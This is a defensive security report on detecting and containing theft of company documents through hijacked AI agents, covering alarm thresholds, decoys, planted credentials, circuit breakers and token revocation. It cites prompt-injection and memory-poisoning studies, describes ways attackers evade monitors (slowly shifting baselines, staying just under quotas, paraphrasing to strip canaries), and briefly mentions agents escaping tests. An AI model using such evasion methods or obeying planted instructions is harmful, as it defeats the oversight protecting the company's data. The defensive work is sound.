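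Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely for each agent. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate per hourly check, an agent is almost certain to have at least one false alarm within a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) measured this effect while looking for stolen model weights hidden in an AI model's answers. It tested 1,000 harmless streams of 250 answers for each model and setting. When a fixed alarm rule checked every answer, the share of harmless streams with a false alarm approached 100%. An "e-process", which keeps a running score of the evidence against normal behaviour, had no false alarms. If its assumptions hold and nothing is wrong, the chance that the score ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often it is checked.

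### Separate thresholds for alerting, slowing and cutting off

The company should set separate thresholds for alerting an analyst and for tripping the circuit breaker. It should accept more false alarms than false trips, because a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, while a false trip can stop a lawyer's work.

| Response | Acceptable false responses | Rate needed per check | Effect of a mistake |
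|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the security team | 2 a day | 1 in 4,800 | Someone looks at the agent's log |
| Slow the agent | 3 a week | 1 in 22,400 | Work takes longer |
| Cut off access | 1 a week | 1 in 67,200 | Work stops until someone restores access |

Slowing the agent limits the loss while someone investigates. If the company reduces the bucket's refill from 30 documents an hour to 10, the refill lets a thief take 40 documents during a four-hour investigation instead of 120. The thief can still use any tokens already in the bucket, so the company may want to empty it as well.

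*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* discusses the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Here, that could mean slowing the contract-review agent after one warning and cutting it off only if another follows within a set time.

Even with the strictest threshold in the table, about 29 of every 30 automatic cut-offs would be false, so staff shouldn't treat a cut-off as proof of theft. The threshold may still be worthwhile if the company can restore a legitimate agent within minutes, because one missed theft can do far more harm than a year of short interruptions.

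In Canale's simulation, automatic action was faster than human review but less accurate. When the system acted automatically on a language model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks, with a median time of 8.9 minutes. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. The system took 16 automatic actions a day, two of them against legitimate activity that resembled an attack.

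### Combining signals

Few single measures can reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 67,200 checks without missing many thefts, but an alarm that requires two measures might. Suppose a high document count and a large share of unfamiliar documents each cause a false alarm once in 250 checks. If those false alarms were independent, both would occur in the same check once in 62,500 checks, or about once a week across the company. If each measure independently detected 90% of thefts, requiring both would detect 81%.

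The document count and the new-folder signal aren't independent, because a takeover makes the agent read more and sends it to new folders. If the new-folder signal accompanied one in ten of the document count's false alarms, the two would coincide once in 2,500 checks, causing nearly four false trips a day. An unfamiliar network address is a better signal to combine with the document count, because busy lawyers don't change where the agent's software runs.

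Requiring two particular signals would miss a thief who triggers only one of them. A running risk score is more flexible. In Canale's system, each signal has a strength s between 0 and 1, and a rule that fires f times a day gets less weight the more often it fires:

```
w = s / (1 + f/10)
new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)
```

With s = 0.6, a rule that fires twice a day has a weight of 0.5. Two such signals raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above Canale's alarm level of 0.7. A rule that fires 50 times a day has a weight of 0.1. The risk halves every six hours.

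With false alarms limited to ten a day, behaviour baselines alone detected 7% of the simulated attacks, and the weighted score detected 49%. After Canale excluded signals that legitimate activity often caused, it detected 63%. Spreading risk between linked accounts, devices and services increased that to 71%.

This method had an advantage in the simulation because the logs were complete and contained every link between accounts and devices. The simulation also had about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. On real login records from the Los Alamos laboratory, with only one type of log, Canale's systems found the activity of a team of test attackers only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

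A language model can help review alarms, but people should make the final decision on serious ones. In Canale's tests, models removed about 90% of false alarms but also dismissed every alarm for 31–44% of the detected attacks. Canale then sent the highest-risk alarms straight to people and let the model dismiss others only when it was very confident. With this design, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to review in the first three simulations, but it dismissed four of 23 in three new ones.

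### Results on agents

Studies of agents themselves have found false alarm rates far too high for an automatic cut-off. Dubey's monitor learns from healthy runs, predicts each next step and applies a cumulative sum to its prediction errors. It uses the text of each step, the tools called and similar data. The full study covers 2,823 runs, mostly by small open models. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). If the invented company's 400 agents each did five runs a day, that rate would produce about 350 false alarms a day.

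Simple checks did better in the same comparison. They recalculated the agent's totals from the data it had received and caught 60% of failures with no false alarms. The failures were mistakes such as wrong sums rather than thefts, but the result supports using exact rules wherever the company can state what a correct run looks like. For example, if the agent is reviewing one supplier's contracts, a rule could flag any document from another supplier's folder.

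*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks that plant instructions in an agent's stored memory. The detector flagged runs in which an agent retrieved from memory before sending a message. Successful attacks through the memory and messaging tools followed that pattern, but so did 24.7–57.6% of harmless runs in tests with 13 models. If 1% of runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would indicate real attacks. Checking the recipient didn't solve the problem, because that rule flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses.

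An agent that reads contracts and then sends someone a report is doing its job, so that sequence is weak evidence of theft.

### Microsoft Entra and Amazon CloudWatch

Microsoft Entra ID Protection, which monitors accounts in Microsoft's identity system, builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections for agents:

- access to resources the agent doesn't usually use
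- a spike in sign-ins
- failed attempts to reach resources it isn't authorised to use
- a sign-in on behalf of a user already considered risky
- an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised
- a match with attack patterns known to Microsoft

None of these six detections counts documents, so a thief who signs in once with the contract-review agent's credential and reads only contracts might not trigger any of them. All six are also "offline", meaning Entra calculates them after the sign-in. Microsoft states that offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, compared with five to ten minutes for real-time ones. In 48 hours, a thief could take 800 documents under the agent's daily quota, or the whole store if only SharePoint's own limits applied.

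Entra's detections are more useful as a second signal. An administrator can set a policy that blocks agents with a high risk level. PowerDMARC, a security vendor, warns that this policy also stops wrongly flagged agents from requesting access tokens, which can break real workflows.

The way staff close an Entra alert also affects later alerts. "Confirm safe" and "Dismiss risk" both clear the risk, but "Confirm safe" also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" lets it continue to do so. If an analyst confirms a thief's first probe as safe, the system could therefore fail to flag the rest of the theft, so "Dismiss risk" is the better choice when the cause is uncertain.

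Amazon CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can track any measurement the company chooses, such as the number of documents each agent reads, if the gateway reports it. It learns the measurement's normal range and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. AWS recommends this adaptive range as a way to reduce false alarms. But a range based on the agent's recent behaviour may adjust to a thief who increases the agent's reading gradually, so the company should also set a fixed limit.

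AWS also recommends using GuardDuty to detect unusual API calls and Macie to find exposed sensitive data, and collecting their findings in one place. These findings could provide signals that don't depend on the document count.

### When normal behaviour changes

An attacker can shift the baseline. Axelsson noted that an intruder might teach an anomaly detector that illegitimate activity is "nothing out of the ordinary", and *From Noise to Signal* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of learned detectors. Suppose the company recalculates the contract-review agent's threshold every week, and a thief increases the total number of documents the agent reads by 5% a week. The daily total stays well below the threshold and reaches 400 documents after about 20 weeks.

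A fixed quota doesn't adjust to past activity, so the 30-day quota of 4,000 would stop this thief in about the seventh week. The company can act sooner by comparing each month with an approved baseline from several months earlier, for example with a cumulative sum. It can also require a person to approve any rise of more than 10%, and it should leave days with unexplained alarms out of the new baseline.

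A thief who has learned the quota might stop just below it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for usage that repeatedly approaches a quota without exceeding it. The contract-review agent has never read more than 350 documents in a day, so reading 360 to 400 on two days in the same month would justify an alert.

Legitimate changes can make normal work look abnormal and trigger false alarms. In Canale's simulated company, false alarms rose only from 30 a day to 35 during a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. Changing the AI model had a much larger effect in Dubey's tests. A monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when Dubey applied it to another, and it was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy.

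*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem with rules for detecting declining performance in long conversations. The rules came from tests on GPT-4o mini. When two other models were tested, a cumulative sum detected only six of 18 declining conversations for the first model and one of 18 for the second. A simple threshold detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised false alarms in six and three of 12 stable conversations.

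*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes of change, including new users, prompts, tools and documents. The company should log the version of each agent's model, prompt and tools, and start a new baseline when one of them changes. Until the new baseline is ready, the old thresholds can still raise alerts but shouldn't cut the agent off, and the fixed quotas stay in force.

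A model can also change without the customer's knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hourly checks that found signs of such changes among 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. By its estimate, the checks cost $0.14 a year, so a company can afford to run them on every model its agents use.

### Replays, simulated thefts and trial periods

As with the quotas, the company can first test a rule by replaying old logs. The replay has to process events in their original order and give the rule only the data that was available when each event occurred.

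Operators can also use old logs to check whether a threshold is too far above normal use. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that run up a company's bill for AI models. No legitimate session cost more than $0.025. The paper considers a breaker set at four times that amount, $0.10, which would have missed 18 of the 69 attack sessions with known prices. The complete defence, which also limits how many steps an agent can take and how much text it carries forward, stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three settings. But a recorded attacker can't react to the defence, so replay alone is too easy a test.

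A simulated theft is a more realistic test. With the owner's agreement, a tester uses the contract-review agent's credential from another machine to read harmless test documents. One test could read as fast as the bucket allows, another could take 60 documents a day, and a third could mix its requests with the agent's normal work. The tester records how many documents each test obtained before the alarm went off.

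A few tests can't establish a precise detection rate. If the company detects 18 of 20 simulated thefts, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The tests should also include methods that the people who set the thresholds didn't anticipate. Canale wrote ten types of attack after tuning the detection rules, and the best system found only 30% of them, compared with 97% of the earlier types.

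Before a rule can cut off agents, it should go through a trial period in which it only records when it would have done so. The agents' owners can then identify the false trips. If the rule goes 201,600 checks without a false trip, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 67,200 checks. A single agent would need 23 years to produce that many checks, but all 400 agents together produce them in 21 days.

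That calculation treats the checks as independent and the agents as similar. But one busy afternoon can affect several checks in a row, and three quiet weeks are a poor guide to activity at the end of a quarter, so the trial should include a quarter-end. The company can then turn on alerts, followed by slowing and finally the cut-off, starting with agents whose work can wait.

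## Tripwires for thefts too small or slow to break a limit

A volume limit caps how many documents a thief can take, regardless of their value. Suppose 100 of the invented company's 2 million documents hold most of the value, such as takeover plans, pricing models and a file of administrator passwords. A thief who read 700 documents at random would have about a 3% chance of getting any of them, but one who could find them by searching could read all 100 in 80 minutes overnight without exceeding any of the contract-review agent's limits.

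A patient thief can also take a lot. In a 30-day period with 22 working days, the agent reads about 3,300 documents, which leaves the thief 700 of the agent's 30-day quota of 4,000, or 8,400 a year. The quota does protect the store as a whole, since copying all of it at that rate would take about 238 years, but 8,400 well-chosen documents could include everything a competitor would pay for.

The thief would have to guess how much of the limit the agent's own work leaves unused, and a wrong guess would trip the breaker. Taking 700 documents in 22 working days is also about 32 a day, which the cumulative sum would probably detect within a month or two. A thief who took ten a day could go unnoticed for much longer. Caps on single requests can also miss slow theft. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool to extract 47% of the 200 records in an agent's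 memory over 20 uses, despite a cap on tool calls per request.

### Why caps protect model weights better

Volume limits protect AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, much better than they protect documents. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are very large files, unlike emails or source code. A cap on all outbound data might therefore stop their theft even if an attacker fully controlled the servers. Copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 20 years at the contract-review agent's limit of 4,000 documents of 1 MB every 30 days. Part of a model is also of little use to a thief, while a stolen contract is useful on the first day.

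Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the company's limits on outbound traffic. Anthropic expects these limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the model weights undetected.

An attacker might instead hide the weights in a model's ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) present a method for checking whether the model would have produced each answer. They estimate that it would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. A theft that takes months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value. Some documents, such as draft financial results, also lose value quickly, but a customer list or trade secret may stay valuable for years.

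A thief can compress documents before sending them out, so a byte limit at the network exit lets through more text than its figure suggests. Compression helps the defender when the target is a model's weights, because text generally compresses better than weights, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes. A company can therefore tighten the cap on data leaving the model's servers and still deliver the model's answers.

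### Requests that don't fit the job

To catch a small theft of documents, the company has to look at what the thief asks for. The tripwires below either ignore volume or need only a few events to trigger. All of them add little overhead at a gateway that already records each request, but some raise many more false alarms than others.

| Tripwire | Legitimate agents that set it off | Noise | Suitable response |
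|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a decoy document | Backup and indexing agents; agents working in the decoy's folder | Low if well placed | Cut off |
| Using a planted credential | Agents that try credentials they find | Very low | Cut off |
| Counting records or listing folder after folder | Migration, indexing and audit agents | Low for other agents | Cut off |
| Searching for passwords or keys | Security and IT support agents | Medium | Slow and alert |
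| First access to an unfamiliar repository | Any agent with a new kind of task | High | Alert |
| Repeated refused requests | Agents with a wrong address or expired permission | High | Alert |

Counting a company's records, as the Salesloft Drift thief did, is not part of the contract-review agent's job, so one such query could justify cutting the agent off. Folder listing needs a small threshold, such as 20 folders listed with no file opened. Administrators can exempt agents whose work requires listing folders, but a thief who steals an exempt agent's credentials gets the exemption too, so those agents should work only from fixed network addresses.

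Searches for secrets are harder to judge by their wording. An alarm on "key" or "password" may be set off by a contract reviewer searching for "key personnel" or for clauses on password security. Longer phrases such as "private key" or "admin password" cause fewer false alarms, but a thief can avoid them by asking how employees sign in remotely. The gateway can also check the results and hold them back if several contain text that looks like a working credential.

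An agent's first visit to a repository is weak evidence of theft if the company counts every folder as a repository. The contract-review agent may open an unfamiliar supplier's folder every day, but it should almost never open the payroll department's site. Counting whole sites instead of folders removes most of the false alarms. A first visit is stronger evidence when it comes from an unfamiliar network address.

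Refusals are weak evidence of theft because agents make so many mistakes. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested small language models as attackers, and in one test all 90 of their requests to export records went to an address that didn't exist. Silverlock warns against treating repeated refusals as a sign that an agent needs more access, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Refusals from many folders are more suspicious than the same failed call repeated 50 times.

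### The arithmetic of decoys

*PHANTOM* (2026) lists four established types of decoy: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Suppose the company scatters 2,000 decoy files among its 2 million documents, so that one document in 1,000 is a decoy. The chance of hitting at least one in n random reads is:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n
```

| Documents read at random | Equivalent to | Chance of hitting a decoy |
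|---|---|---|
| 30 | One normal task run | 3% |
| 60 | A full token bucket | 6% |
| 150 | The agent's normal day | 14% |
| 700 | The patient thief's month | 50% |
| 4,000 | The whole 30-day quota | 98% |

Over a year, the patient thief would almost certainly hit a decoy. But a legitimate agent that read 150 random documents a day would hit one on about 14% of days. If all 400 agents read that way, the company would have about 56 false trips every working day. Adding decoys doesn't help, because it makes both the thief and legitimate agents more likely to hit one.

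Decoys are useful only in places where thieves look and legitimate agents don't. For the contract-review agent, those places could include payroll, board papers or IT administration. If the company also wants decoys among the contracts, it can write them for invented suppliers that no real document mentions, so the agent never reaches the decoys by following references.

A search can still show the agent an extract from a decoy file, because the agent doesn't choose which extracts a query returns. If that extract were enough to trip the breaker, an ordinary query could cut the agent off. A safer rule is to send an alert when a search returns a decoy's extract and cut off access only when the agent opens the whole file. The company can also filter the agent's normal searches to the folders it needs. A thief using the agent's credential without that filter would see the decoys.

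Some software, such as backup programs and virus scanners, opens every file. The company has to exempt this software from decoy alerts, so decoys can't reveal the theft of its credentials.

### Where thieves look

Real thieves, such as Storm-2949 and BlackFile, search for what they want instead of reading at random, so a few well-placed decoys are much more effective than thousands of scattered ones.

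Suppose a search for administrator passwords finds 40 documents, five of them decoys, and the thief opens ten of the 40 at random. The thief has a 78% chance of opening at least one decoy. If the company had only scattered its 2,000 decoys through the store, the chance over ten reads would be about 1%.

Even 2,000 decoys will have no effect if the thief searches for a takeover by its code name and no decoy mentions that name. The company should start with its most valuable documents, list the searches a thief would use to find them, and make sure decoys appear near the top of the results. It should repeat those searches regularly, because new documents can push the decoys down.

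The decoys must also be hard to filter out. If one account created all 2,000 on the same afternoon, a script could skip every file with that author and date. Decoys need varied authors, dates and formats, and the gateway should keep the decoy list outside the document store. AI attackers may be especially good at spotting such mistakes. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attacking agents can recognise and avoid honeypots (whole decoy systems).

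### Planted credentials

A planted credential is a fake password or key that grants no access and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Planted in a document, it can reveal a theft even after the document has left the company. If Cloudflare had planted fake API tokens in its support cases, it might have detected the theft when the thief tried one. But Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the real tokens, so the thief may not have tried any.

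Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for this kind of bait. If an attacker can see m real credentials and k planted ones, and picks one at random, the chance of detection is:

```
chance = k / (m + k) × (1 − miss rate)
```

With one real password, four planted ones and a perfect detector, the chance of catching the thief is 80%. It can fall to nearly zero if something nearby identifies the real password, such as a note naming the database it opens, so the decoys need equally convincing notes. Moving the real password out of the document is better still, because then every credential the thief finds there is fake.

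Chauhan and Revankar also studied leaks spread over a conversation, in which an attacker might extract a secret one character at a time. They built 50 conversations of 20 turns, with four to eight small leaks per conversation. A running total of the estimated leakage caught attacks that checks on each turn missed. The set was small and artificial, but the result supports using a cumulative sum for documents too.

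### Experiments with language models

Ghifiardi's tests suggest that bait works on AI attackers only if they have a reason to take it. A model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked the real key. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six calls.

Ghifiardi then put the bait in the attacker's path by replacing the leaked key with a planted one. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model attacked 20 times under each of three conditions.

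| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, so the planted key then helped only with detection. A company that finds a real password in a shared folder should therefore remove it before planting fakes. In the one session without a cut-off, the model tried a credential that was neither the real key nor the planted one.

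Bait can also trigger a fast response. In a test on Google Cloud, an attacker with a valid access token logged in to a decoy service, and the system refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

But legitimate agents can take bait too. In another test, one had the correct key in its instructions, yet it opened the debugging page, chose the planted key and lost its access. Ghifiardi concludes that an agent's use of bait is strong but not conclusive evidence, and favours a cut-off that is easy to reverse. An agent whose own login has failed may be especially likely to use a password it finds in a file. The company should tell its agents never to use credentials they find, and keep planted ones out of the documents they normally read.

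These models were far weaker than the leading ones in late 2026. Stronger attackers may recognise more bait, and stronger legitimate agents may follow their instructions better.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) tested decoy documents against ransomware that uses a language model to choose and analyse files. Each decoy's text contained a hidden identifier. One method hides the identifier by swapping spaces and letters for lookalikes and adding invisible characters. Another generates new text and encodes the identifier in its choice of words. A proxy between the ransomware and its model looked for these identifiers and blocked all further requests once it found one.

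The test store held 288 files, including two decoys. Ten random picks would have included a decoy only about 7% of the time. But the ransomware chose its ten files by name, and the researchers had given some decoys names such as "Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt". The proxy caught the attack in both defended runs, after 63 and 113 seconds, before the ransomware encrypted any files. An undefended attack finished in 177 seconds. The detector produced no false matches in 800 attempts to decode unmarked documents.

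Each type of decoy was tested only once. An attacker can defeat the method by having a model paraphrase the text first, or by running the model on a machine whose traffic the proxy can't see. A company can still use the method on its own agents by scanning what they send to outside models. The company should mark only decoys, because a mark in a real contract would set off the alarm whenever the contract-review agent sent that contract to an outside model.

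Waiting for a planted phrase to appear in a model's answer is less reliable. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) notes that a model can read a page without repeating the phrase. Using several independent phrases makes accidental matches very unlikely, but doesn't detect reads that leave no trace in the answer. A tripwire should therefore trigger when the agent reads the phrase.

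### The Trust Ratchet

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model instead removes the agent's ways of sending out a sensitive document before letting the agent read it. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet, because a task run can lose abilities but never regain them. A hijacked agent can therefore do little with even a single valuable document.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two of the company's ledgers every night:

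1. Before the run starts, a policy lists everything it may do. It may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, contact vendor support and post a summary to the finance team. The policy also states which data is protected.
2. The agent requests the report. The software around the model recognises it as protected and holds it back.
3. The system removes the run's access to the processor and to vendor support. The ledgers and the finance summary remain available.
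4. Every component that enforces the policy stops using the old permissions. The agent's software cancels or finishes old work, the network closes affected connections, and each component confirms the change.
5. Once all of them have confirmed, the model receives the report. If a confirmation is missing or late, the report stays blocked.

One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but its software blocks the attempt because the run no longer has access to support. The network would also block a direct connection. The agent can't hide the history in the finance summary either, which accepts only a status and numerical totals, with no free text.

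The ratchet also blocks legitimate work. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will refuse harmless actions, especially while the company's data labels are coarse. Suppose one in five of the contract-review agent's runs ends with an email asking a supplier for a missing amendment. If every contract counts as protected, the ratchet would block all of these emails. Nobody can restore the permission during a run, so each email needs a new run with its own approval. The new run could receive just the supplier's name and the amendment's number, but only after an authorised step has confirmed that these details are safe to release.

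Better labels let more runs keep their email access. If only a tenth of the contracts are protected, most runs can keep it. But a run that reads an unlabelled merger agreement would keep its access too. Because every component must confirm, one faulty component can also stop all reading of protected documents.

A contract reviewer needs to write in sentences, so its output can't be as narrow as the finance summary. The company can instead fix the recipient, limit the length and remove links. Removing links matters because PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork sent its download links to the user's own Teams chat, a channel that a ratchet would probably have left open.

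The ratchet can't stop a thief who steals a credential and calls the document store directly, because the store's reply already contains the document. Cloudflare's model guards against this by requiring a second key with each credential. If the thief also gets that key, or the document store doesn't check it, the company has to rely on its limits and the decoys.

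## What happens when the breaker trips

Quotas, anomaly thresholds and tripwires determine when the circuit breaker trips. The breaker then has to stop the agent from reading documents and keep it stopped until someone knows the cause.

### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker is closed while it lets calls through and open while it rejects them. When a timer runs out, the open breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, successful trials close the breaker and reset its failure count, while a single failure opens it again and restarts the timer. The standard breaker for web requests in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, stays open for only five seconds by default.

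A document breaker can use the same states, but it needs different conditions for moving between them.

| Change of state | Failing service | Suspected theft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to open | Too many calls fail | The agent reaches a quota or cut-off threshold, or sets off a tripwire |
| Open to half-open | The timer runs out | Someone finds the cause and, if necessary, replaces the credential |
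| Half-open to closed | Trial calls succeed | The agent reads normally for two working days under a reduced limit |
| Half-open to open | A trial call fails | Any new warning |

A timer suits a failing service, which may recover while callers wait, but a thief loses nothing by waiting. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the system cut off three attacking agents for 15 minutes. They sent 58 more requests after being cut off, and some tried the planted key again minutes later. Suppose the contract-review agent's breaker also closed after 15 minutes, and a thief got five documents each time before opening another decoy. The thief would reach the daily quota of 400 documents in about 20 hours, so the breaker would slow the theft but not prevent it.

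People have to decide when to restore access. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends that administrators be able to force a breaker open or closed. For document retrieval, anyone on the security team should be able to open the breaker to cut off access, but closing it to restore access should require more authority.

In the half-open state, the contract-review agent might have a bucket of ten tokens that refills at ten an hour, with tokens valid only for the folders its current tasks need. It could then read at most 90 documents in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than its usual 150 but enough for urgent reviews. The lower limit also reduces how many documents the thief can take if they still have access.

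### Matching the response to the evidence

Suspending an agent's identity stops all its work, and weak evidence may not justify that. *Beyond Training* describes Anthropic's usage policy for its AI models, which sets out steps from throttling to suspension to termination. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for contracts that govern agents, recommends that the parties agree in advance to narrow an agent's scope instead of revoking its authority where a full stop would cause significant loss. A company can draw up similar steps for document access.

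| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What a thief could still read |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | One unusual count | Ten documents an hour, plus any tokens left in the bucket |
| Narrow its scope to the current task's folders | Reads from unrelated folders | Anything in the task's folders |
| Require approval for sensitive documents | Searches for passwords, or a first visit to a sensitive site | Documents that nobody has labelled as sensitive |
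| Suspend the task run | A run that reaches its limit or appears to follow planted instructions | Anything the credential can reach outside that run |
| Suspend the identity | An opened decoy, a planted credential, or a high count from an unfamiliar network address | Nothing, once the suspension takes effect everywhere |

Suspending only the affected run suits prompt injection, because the credential may be safe and the agent's other runs may never have read the planted text. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen the credential and calls the document store directly. A network address outside the agent's usual servers suggests a stolen credential, while injection or malfunction is more likely if the requests come from those servers. If the evidence is unclear, suspending the agent's identity is safer, provided the company can restore a legitimate agent quickly.

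Approvals work only if they are rare. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the volume of agents' activity tires human overseers and leads them to trust the automation too much. A lawyer asked to approve all 150 of the agent's daily reads would probably stop checking them, so the company should require approval only for a few sensitive documents.

The company can also revoke one kind of credential and leave others working. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes this option, which GitHub added in August 2026. Administrators can now delete a user's personal access tokens without touching the keys the user needs for other work. Previously, the emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once. Revoking only one kind is safe only if the company knows which credentials the thief has.

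Where agents work together, selective containment can save a lot of useful work. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that traces how one agent's actions have affected others, then looks for the smallest set of connections to cut before a deadline. In tests, nothing leaked once the barriers were in place, and the system kept 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than the other leak-free methods. Those tests included smart-home devices and other physical equipment, so the figures may not apply to document retrieval.

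### AWS's containment sequence

AWS recommends an automatic sequence for an agent whose behaviour crosses a severity threshold:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, which is AWS's term for an identity with a set of permissions. The role itself remains for investigators to examine.
3. Broadcast a quarantine event, so that workflows that depend on the agent switch to a fallback.
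4. Restore access only through a logged procedure that needs more than one person's authorisation.

AWS puts the snapshot first to preserve evidence that the agent's own logs may not contain. If a hidden line in a contract misled the agent, the agent's memory may show which text it read and what it planned to do next. If the agent loses its credentials, it could crash or restart, which might erase that memory.

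But the agent can keep reading during the snapshot. In a two-minute snapshot with the bucket in place, a thief gets one more document if the bucket is empty, or 61 if it is full. Under SharePoint's limits alone, the thief gets 7,500. The export of Cloudflare's support cases took 202 seconds, so about 60% of the data would have left during a two-minute snapshot if it left at a steady pace. If the thief is using a stolen credential on another machine, the agent's memory holds no trace of the theft, so the company would gain nothing from the delay.

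A better order is to block delivery at the gateway, then take the snapshot, then revoke the credentials. Blocking delivery leaves the agent's memory intact, although the agent may react to the refusals. Pausing the agent's software prevents that reaction. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), which describes a security system for agents on supercomputers, reports a test in which the system paused 16 agents for 10.2 seconds. No agent sent a request to its model during the pause, but one request sent earlier still completed. If the agent's credential also works directly at the document store, the company should revoke it before taking the snapshot.

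Requiring several people to approve restoring access guards against a hasty reset, like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its tests before it understood how the agents had escaped. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, and most automatic cut-offs will be false alarms. An agent cut off at night might stay offline until a second approver is available in the morning. The company could let one analyst move an agent to the half-open state if an unusual count tripped the breaker, but require two people, a known cause and a new credential if a tripwire did.

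### Why stopping the process is not enough

An administrator who sees an agent misbehaving may stop its software without revoking its credentials. AWS lists this as a common mistake because someone can restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. Anyone who has stolen the credentials can also keep using them.

Work that the agent has already handed to other systems can also continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that places a message in a queue before someone shuts it down. Another worker can still pick up the message and carry out the action, even after the controller has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the task's credential and detected that the process has exited.

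Suppose the contract-review agent has scheduled an export of 900 agreements for 6:00 p.m., and the breaker trips at 5:50. If the export service checked the agent's permission only when it accepted the job, the export will still run. To stop it, the company has to cancel the job at the export service or make that service check the permission again just before it delivers anything.

Zhu and Wang tested this kind of late check, which they call a fence. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired its authority centrally. The action failed in two runs that also had a fence, including after a restart and when an outdated process tried it. Their system reports that an agent's authority has ended only if every registered service confirms it. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not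 change it to success.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent that is shutting down signal its sub-agents to do the same. In case the signal fails, every sub-agent should also have a time limit after which it shuts itself down, and the platform should cap how many sub-agents can run at once.

### How long access outlasts a revocation

An access token from Microsoft's identity service contains its own expiry time and permissions. The data source normally checks these, but not whether an administrator has since cancelled the user's access. Revoking a user's sessions stops a thief from getting new access tokens, but an existing one can keep working for up to 90 minutes, according to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

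Continuous access evaluation shortens that delay. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, the identity service notifies the data source, which rejects the account's access tokens even if they haven't expired. Microsoft aims for near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW, a security company, measured the delay three times for each type of event at four services. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

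Many access tokens don't have this protection. ERNW found support for it in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check, and saw no sign of it in Azure Key Vault, the type of store from which Storm-2949 took passwords. The software requesting an access token also chooses whether to ask for a protected one, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for an ordinary one unless the company has tied refresh tokens to particular devices. Protected access tokens can last up to 28 hours, so they may give a thief more time than ordinary ones if no event triggers a revocation.

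Continuous access evaluation is more limited for agents that use their own authority than for users. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests sent through Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, which are accounts that Azure maintains for software. An administrator can revoke an application's access early by marking it as compromised, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that this works only if the access token contains a particular entry. Without that entry, access lasts until the token expires, usually after 60 to 90 minutes.

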